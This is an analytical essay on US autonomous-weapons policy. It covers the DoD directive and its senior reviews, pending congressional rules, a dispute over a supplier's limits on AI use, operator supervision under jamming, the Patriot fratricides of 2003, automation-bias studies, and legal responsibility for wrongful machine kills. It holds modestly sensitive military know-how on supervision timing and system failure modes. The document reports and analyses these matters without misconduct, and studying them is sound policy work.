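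The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called the word "a flexible term" and said the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since the destroyer's crew and the drone's operator face different problems. But it also means that the fact that a weapon chose its own target is not enough to show that it breaks the rule.

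The directive allows senior officials to authorise an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but it does not give general permission for such weapons. Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise them. The text does not settle whether officials have approved one, and the department does not publish those decisions.

### What is known about the reviews

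In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". The United States already had autonomous weapons, including Phalanx, which had been in service for decades. There may have been no review because every autonomous weapon was exempt or already in service, or because the armed services kept a person selecting targets partly to avoid it.

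The department has since become less open. At a conference in August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but that the details were "not unclassified". The next month, a spokesperson refused to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason. The official's remark suggests that at least one review had begun, though it may have meant only that the new procedure was in operation.

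In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. Outsiders therefore do not know how many weapons the officials have approved, or whether they have ever refused one.

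Some members of Congress should know more, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This lets a few elected people check the officials' work. Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is easy to justify, because an enemy could exploit them, but it is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning how many weapons the officials had approved or rejected.

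### An update that has not appeared

The department has revised the directive cautiously. It issued the first version in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023 with the core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. He attributes the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the next version within 90 days, by 3 September. As of 8 December, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it. If so, it has to notify the defence committees of the change within 30 days and explain its reasons.

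The memorandum only roughly describes what the update should contain. The White House wants the department to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might include the senior review. It also wants AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that searches for targets on its own despite jamming fits the first aim much better than the second.

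Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, objected to the deadline within a week. Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to accidental attacks on American troops and on civilians in host countries. He added that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. This is a good argument for careful review even for someone who cares only about military strength. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

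The department has meanwhile been reorganising the people who buy and use autonomous systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had created a manager for unmanned systems across the department. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines for setting it up. The 2023 text makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for approval. If the new bodies start choosing weapons themselves, the update should say which of them must submit those weapons for approval.

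### What Congress might put into law

The department can change its own directive, so several members of Congress want to put parts of it into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added such provisions to its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace that phrase to Senator Mark Kelly.

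Under the committee's list of features, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to send them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The targeting records would be particularly useful to an investigator, because they could show whether a drone mistook a lorry for a launcher or correctly identified a launcher that an officer should have ruled out.

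The committee's rules might be stricter than the directive. The officials can currently approve a drone that nobody supervises, but the committee's version might not permit one that attacks after losing its link. That depends largely on whether a weapon "allows" supervision if the operator can watch it only until jamming starts. However, the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these weapons.

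NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgement would look like. The list of features answers this only in part, because it covers what the machine must let a person do, and an inattentive operator may still not know enough to use the stop button. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

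Senator Adam Schiff introduced separate design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The House's draft would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" people's decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

None of this was law by 8 December. On that day the House and the Senate each released a version of the defence bill, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it before any of its provisions can bind the department.

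### Whether to change the definition

Senior officials review only weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, so changing the definition could change which weapons they review. Just Security proposes keeping the present classes and clarifying how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. This would help with the case of the drone swarm whose target, a tank formation, has scattered. A narrow definition of the term would send more weapons to review, because the services could classify fewer of them as semi-autonomous.

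CSIS wants a larger change. Under its proposal, any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention would count as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands many munitions. Suppose a command program assigns targets to a hundred simple drones, and each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. Someone who examined one drone would find almost no autonomy, because the program makes all the choices. CSIS is right on this point, and the officials should review the program and the drones together.

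The wider definition would still exclude from senior review a program that only proposes targets to an officer who approves them, though the House's proposed guidelines would cover it. Mistakes at that stage can be just as deadly. Early in the war in Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It is not clear that AI had any part in the mistake, but a wrong label can cause errors by both a program and the officer who checks its list.

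A bill before the U.S. Congress would instead put a definition almost identical to the current one into law. The department could then no longer narrow the definition on its own, but correcting it would take longer.

### A supplier that wanted its own limits

The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may add limits of its own. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the department responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

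NSPM-11 extended the government's position to other companies. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The government has a strong case against letting a manufacturer build a hidden off switch into a weapon. A commander cannot take responsibility for a weapon that the manufacturer might turn off during an attack, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. The case is weaker against a limit that both sides agree to in a contract before the weapon enters service, because the commander can know about it and plan around it.

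The term "any lawful use" also does little to reassure a company that wants to keep its software out of fully autonomous weapons. American law does not ban such weapons, and the senior review is a policy that the department can waive or rewrite. If Congress limited these weapons by law, "lawful use" would be subject to those limits, and a supplier would have less reason to insist on its own.

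## Human supervision while the weapon is in use

Senior officials may approve a type of weapon years before anyone fires it. By the time of a particular attack, the only person able to stop it may be a supervisor with a screen and a radio. Her options depend on when she acts and whether her signals reach the weapon.

### From permission to the log

| What the supervisor can do | When | What she needs | What happens if she does nothing |
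|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits of area, time and target | Before launch | Knowledge of the area and the weapon | The weapon follows whatever limits it already has |
| Give permission | Before each shot | A link in both directions | The weapon holds its fire |
| Veto | After the weapon picks a target and before it fires | A link in both directions | The weapon fires |
| Abort | After the shot and before impact | A link to a munition that can turn away or destroy itself | The munition strikes |
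| Read the log | Afterwards | A weapon that returns or has sent its data | Nobody learns why it fired |

If a supervisor is distracted, a weapon that needs her permission will not fire, but one that she can only veto will, even though she may see the same picture and press the same button in both cases. The American Patriot air defence system offers both arrangements. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for some 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

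### When the radio link fails

A supervisor can lose these options gradually. Suppose an enemy starts to jam communications with an armed boat that is hunting missile craft. Video will probably fail first because it needs the most bandwidth. The officer still receives the words "missile craft" and a position, and can answer yes or no, but she has no video to check the label against. Then messages start arriving 20 seconds late. She can still give permission, because the boat waits for it, but a veto may arrive after the shot.

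If the boat's reports stop altogether, she may still be able to send orders, but she no longer knows when one is needed. The only useful order she can give is to recall the boat. If her own signals also fail, only the limits she set beforehand still constrain the boat, and if it then sinks, she will not have its log.

Engineers should expect denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited communications, which Sofia and colleagues treat as a normal condition for military software. The Department of Defense lists degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, so designers have to reduce the risk that a lost link leads to an unintended engagement.

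A planner can make up for part of the loss with checkpoints and default actions. She might order the boat to stop outside the harbour, where its radio still works, and request permission to enter. If it gets no answer within ten minutes, it goes home. But an enemy can then make the boat turn back just by jamming its radio.

She could instead give a permission that expires after ten minutes unless she renews it. If the link fails just after a renewal, a boat moving at 20 knots can travel a little over three nautical miles before it has to hold its fire. She can draw a circle of that radius around the boat on a chart and see whether a ferry route crosses it. A shorter permission shrinks the circle, but then even brief jamming will interrupt the mission.

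The department requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to break off or ask an operator. Without a link to the operator, it can only break off. A boat can turn round, but a drone with a warhead and little fuel has to come down somewhere, so the planner must also choose where.

### What the department asks of screens and crews

The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

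The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. A good course for the boat's supervisors would teach them that the camera confuses trawlers with missile craft at dusk, and let them practise catching the mistake.

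These requirements are sensible, but the department specifies no times for them, and a few seconds can affect whether an operator is able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

### Fifty-three seconds to stop a missile

Suppose the boat shows its supervisor each target 20 seconds before firing. Its missile takes 40 seconds to fly 12 kilometres at 300 metres per second, so it hits 60 seconds after the alert. An abort order must reach the missile at least 5 seconds before impact, and the link delays messages by one second in each direction. The supervisor therefore has 60 − 5 − 2 = 53 seconds to decide whether to abort.

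| What she has to do | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 |
| Understand what the boat is attacking and what is nearby | 20 |
| Decide and send the order | 5 |
| Total | 30 |

She can abort with 23 seconds to spare, but she cannot veto the launch, because the 20 − 2 = 18 seconds available for that are too few. Her supervision therefore depends on the missile's ability to turn away. With a cheaper missile that lacked this ability, she could not intervene.

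Now suppose she supervises two boats, and both alert her at once. She finishes with the second alert after 60 seconds, 7 seconds too late. If she supervises ten boats and each finds a target about once every 20 minutes, she gets an alert every two minutes on average. Whenever two alerts come less than 7 seconds apart, she will miss the deadline for the later one. If the alerts come at random, this happens to about 6 percent of them. In a battle it would happen much more often, because ten boats hunting the same flotilla are likely to find it at the same time.

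The navy could hire more supervisors, which costs money, or make each boat wait for permission, which may let a missile craft fire first. Waiting may be the worse choice against many missiles at once. Hawley, who is deeply sceptical about how well people supervise machines, accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation and that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

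### Two aircraft that Patriot shot down

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display had indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, was coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply, and fired.

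The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced the accident to many earlier decisions and faults. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to the aircrew. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

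*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Two allies died even though a person made the decision to fire.

After that, commanders wanted to double-check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby, which left the system in automatic mode but unable to shoot. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

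The checkpoint the commanders had added failed because the same order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another. The department now requires an interface to indicate clearly what the system will do, which addresses this kind of mistake. A warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have saved the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight.

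### Why the crews trusted the machine

American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriots destroyed about one allied aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a system that very rarely misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

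A crew could reasonably fire even if it knew this. According to estimates in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. At 1,000 and 10 deaths, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1 percent. This supports firing quickly at apparent ballistic missiles, and it suggests that better identification would have helped more than bolder operators. The argument is weaker for the shot at the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile would have threatened the battery and not a city.

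The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for this war. It recommended more operator involvement and control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed to follow all air traffic had declined because training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

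Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, blames "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators without checking that people can do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's own board concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

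Better training may not solve the problem of attention. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

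Crews can also err by rejecting a machine's correct answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice, is called algorithm aversion.

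Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

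People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more trusting without making her better at spotting errors. The evidence is indirect, however, because switching was correct when the advice was correct.

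Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
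| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimate is more useful to a commander, who wants to know what her operator will do when the machine is wrong. Even the cadets would follow about one wrong recommendation in twelve, though they could have seen the mistake.

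The figures for rejecting correct advice look too high, and I would not conclude from them that officers ignore good advice nearly half the time. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers had kept every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The study also cannot establish that military training made the difference. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, the public came from nine countries, and the cadets got 77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups remain. The cadets' survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how an operator would perform after waiting all night for an alarm.

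Other research offers some evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many experiments that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and that it was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The Patriot crews were also professionals doing their own job, but they had a minute to decide, little outside information and an organisation that told them to trust the machine.

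A more reliable weapon may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A supervisor whose boat has been right 999 times has had little practice at catching mistakes. Instructors can provide that practice by adding false targets to exercises without warning. Designers can also give her an independent source to check, such as a chart of civilian traffic, because a second view from the boat's own camera would probably repeat the boat's mistake.

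### Control before anyone reaches the trigger

Many officers would say that the last minute before firing gets too much attention. Long before a boat fires, other people have chosen the enemy force, the area, the weapon and the rules of engagement, and lawyers may have reviewed the plan. The Department of Defense takes a similar view. Its senior reviewers look for human judgement in a weapon's "planning and employment processes", which cover much more than the moment of firing.

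Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the usual idea of human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that this idea will become a hindrance as each soldier directs more robots. They propose that a commander direct robots somewhat as she directs trusted subordinates, by stating her purpose, the result she wants and the constraints, and leaving the details to them.

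This resembles the Naval Postgraduate School's approach to mission plans, and it suits a boat that will be out of contact anyway. But commanders can leave details to a good lieutenant because he understands what they want. If he finds a ferry where he expected a missile craft, he knows not to sink it, even if his orders didn't mention ferries. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

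The loss of the Tornado partly supports the officers' reply. Narrower software criteria, a different return route or the missing codes might have saved the aircraft even if the crew at the console had been no quicker or wiser. But the case also shows that control spread among many people can fail, because each of them handled one part and nobody put the parts together. Planning works best for facts that stay true, such as the position of a hospital, and much less well for facts that change, such as the position of a ferry.

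AI is also reducing the number of people who plan. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

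A staff of 2,000 preparing 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day can spend 20 person-hours on each target, while a staff of 20 can spend 12 person-minutes. Much of the larger staff's work was probably moving data around, which software can do well, so human judgement falls by less than the hours do. Still, fewer people will be able to notice that a building on the list has become a school. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an organisation could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then approved a bad target would be following procedure, as the Patriot crew was.

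A commander who relies on planning to control the weapon should therefore record the facts her approval depends on, such as the absence of ferries, and name someone to watch for changes. If nobody can watch because the link is down, the approval should expire.

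## Who is responsible when the machine kills wrongly

Suppose a US Navy underwater vehicle is programmed, in wartime, to search a stretch of sea and torpedo any missile craft it finds. Engineers have checked its mission plan, testers and lawyers have passed it, and senior officials have approved it. Its software does not change once it leaves harbour. A lieutenant launches it on his commander's orders. Some hours later, out of radio contact, it mistakes a trawler for a missile craft and sinks it, killing six fishermen.

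In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the term for harm that an autonomous machine causes and for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Whether the trawler is such a case depends on what people knew before the launch and on whether "responsible" means deserving punishment, owing an explanation or having to pay.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

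A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the rover chose its route partly from what it had learned on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so the accident doesn't prove that the rover was defective. Matthias concludes that neither the operator nor the programmer had enough control to take the blame. He also thinks society will not give up such machines.

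Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns this into an argument against using them in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to put on trial. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, particularly those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers about the weapon's limits, or if it made a choice they could neither predict nor control. Parents do not answer for their grown-up children.
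3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because her orders did not determine what it did.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow's opening premise is that an army owes respect to the people it kills. If no one answers for their deaths, the army treats them "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

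The third premise is the most controversial, because armies already blame the commander when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but he compares future ones to child soldiers. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to be blamed. An army could still hold the commander responsible for everything in order to do justice to the dead, but this would be unfair to her.

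### Is there really a gap?

Oimann sorts the replies by people's views on whether the responsibility gap exists, whether it is new and whether anyone can close it. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous". Sparrow says that autonomy and moral responsibility go together. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that whatever is responsible must be autonomous, but says that a machine can be autonomous in a technical sense without raising any question of responsibility.

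The underwater vehicle is autonomous in the Department of Defense's sense, but it has no purposes of its own and has learned nothing since it left harbour. Sparrow's argument concerns machines with something like beliefs and values, so by his own account this one is closer to the artillery shell. Leveringhaus also finds that some of the usual moral arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, and he considers the unpredictability of autonomous weapons the real problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether.

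Matthias's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only that the machine be unpredictable. But he rejects statistics too quickly, on the ground that knowing how often a machine works well doesn't guarantee that it won't make mistakes. People are routinely held responsible for statistical risks. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict whether he will hit a child, or which one, but he is still to blame if he does.

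Suppose testers had reported that the vehicle mistakes 2 percent of trawlers for missile craft at dusk, and the commander expected it to meet five trawlers. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. Although she could not know which trawler, if any, the vehicle would attack, she knew she was taking roughly a one-in-ten chance of an attack on fishermen, and she could have kept it in harbour. If nobody had measured the error rate, somebody still decided to send the vehicle out without knowing how often it made this mistake.

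Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases some person will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. He is right about the decision to deploy, but "everything" goes too far, because a commander can take a very small risk for a good reason, after careful checks, and still be unlucky. She is then responsible for a reasonable decision with a terrible result, and it is hard to see what she should be punished for.

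Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the chain of command. This suits the trawler case, in which one officer chose the area, another accepted the risk and a third launched the vehicle. But if each acted reasonably, sharing responsibility among them still leaves no one who deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies had this "problem of many hands" long before machines could learn. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes a form of collective responsibility to deal with it.

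Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that too many people are responsible, not too few. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and go home. He owes the parents an account of what happened, some assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

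Kiener thinks anyone who helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it in this way, even if they were not at fault. By that test, the engineer who trained the vehicle's software, the testers, the lieutenant and the commander all owe the fishermen's families an answer, and none of them can avoid this by blaming the others.

This meets Sparrow's demand that the families learn who was responsible and why. It does not give them anyone to punish, because Kiener excuses people who took proper care, so the gap in blame remains. That may be the right result, since it isn't unjust to leave innocent people unpunished. But a navy could get used to it. If every wrongful sinking ends with a finding that everyone took reasonable care, officers have less reason to take more care next time.

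### Four things that can be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the gap into four. Applied to the trawler, their division looks like this:

| Type of gap | What it might mean here |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame |
| Moral accountability | The commander cannot explain to the families why the software took a trawler for a missile craft |
| Public accountability | The navy keeps the investigation secret, so citizens get no explanation |
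| Active responsibility | Beforehand, nobody saw it as their job to find out when the fishing season started |

The division is useful because the remedies differ. Software that can explain its classifications might help the commander, but not citizens who never see its explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise people who expect better software or new liability laws to solve the whole problem. They also criticise Matthias and Sparrow for treating it as insoluble after looking mainly at blame.

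The active gap deserves the most attention, because closing it might have saved the fishermen, but the public gap may be the hardest to close. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive autonomous cyber weapons. They examined six oversight bodies in democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often also bar them from learning about particular current operations.

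### What a prosecutor must prove against the lieutenant

Blycha and colleagues note that the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle does not settle which person a court should convict.

For the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must prove intent. The court's judges have generally read its statute to mean that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was willing to accept recklessness for such attacks. The United States is not a member of the court and rejects its authority over Americans, but the court could claim jurisdiction if the trawler was registered in a member state. American military law also has lesser offences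 that require less than intent.

| What the lieutenant knew at launch | Where he probably stands |
|---|---|
| The vehicle had passed its tests, and nobody expected trawlers | An honest mistake and no crime |
| He had a warning about trawlers at dusk but carelessly failed to read it | Possibly dereliction of duty or negligent homicide under American military law, but not a war crime at the international court |
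| He knew that trawlers were there and that the vehicle often confused them, and launched it anyway without good reason | Possibly manslaughter, and possibly a war crime by the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard |
| He knew the only vessel in the area was a trawler and wanted it sunk | A war crime |

The law can easily deal with an officer who uses a machine as cover. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long had doctrines for people who direct the acts of others. Someone who sends an unwitting child to deliver poison is guilty of the poisoning. A court could treat the vehicle like that child if the lieutenant had set it to attack fishing boats and then reported a malfunction. These doctrines do not apply if he never intended such an attack, and most errors by recognition software are likely to fall in the top two rows of the table.

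### The commander of a machine

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if forces under her control committed crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine applies only if someone else committed a crime. If the lieutenant deliberately sank the trawler, it applies as usual. If he made an honest mistake and the error was in the software, nobody under her command committed a crime, because the vehicle cannot form an intention. She failed to prevent an accident, which the doctrine does not cover.

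Malik and colleagues see the knowledge requirement as a further obstacle to holding a commander responsible. In the *Blaškić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required information that actually put the commander on notice. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader. But a fast autonomous system may give no warning before it does harm, and knowing in general what the system can do might not count as a warning.

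They also quote the tribunal as saying that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. The tribunal wrote that about people who order crimes, for whom it required awareness of a "substantial likelihood", but the passage is still a useful guide to how a court might judge this commander's own order. A one-in-ten chance of killing fishermen might be substantial, but a one-in-a-million chance would not be.

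It is better to examine the commander's own order. She planned the attack and decided on it, so she had a duty to take feasible precautions. An investigator can ask why she ignored the fishing season without first finding a subordinate guilty. If she sends the same software back to the same waters after the first sinking, she can no longer claim that she did not know the risk. Relying on such warnings works only if reports of these failures reach every commander who uses the vehicle, not just the one whose vehicle sank the trawler.

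### The state and the manufacturer

The sinking is much easier to connect to the United States than to any of its officers. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. A navy is a state organ, so, as Malik and colleagues explain, it does not matter who or what carried out the attack.

The fishermen's government would still have to prove that the attack broke an international obligation, for example because the navy failed to take feasible precautions. If the navy took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, the attack would still be attributable to the United States, but it might not be unlawful, and the United States might owe nothing.

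The families would do no better in an American court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the dead sued the government and the manufacturers of the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims. Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat in time of war, and the court reasoned that forces in an authorised action owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire on. The court also extended this protection to the manufacturers.

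Manufacturers also have the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

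These conditions are easier to apply to a hatch than to a neural network. Suppose the Navy required only that the software classify 95 percent of vessels correctly, and the company chose the sonar recordings for training it. If the recordings included hardly any trawlers, the company could say that its product met the specification. The families could reply that the defect was the choice of recordings, which the Navy had never approved. A court might well agree with the families, since the defence exists to protect the government's design decisions, not the contractor's.

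The duty to warn is the most valuable part of the rule. A company that knew about the trawlers and kept quiet loses the defence. If it did warn the Navy, responsibility moves to the officials who bought the vehicle anyway, much as Sparrow says about programmers who disclose a weapon's limits. But in a wartime case like this one, a court that followed *Koohi* would probably dismiss the claim before considering the warning.

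### Liable "even if unforeseen"

The Naval Postgraduate School group offers a much simpler rule. Anyone who decides to deploy an unmanned system capable of lethal action is liable for what it does, "even if unforeseen". Investigators would always know where to start, and the commander who deploys a system would have a strong reason to read its test reports.

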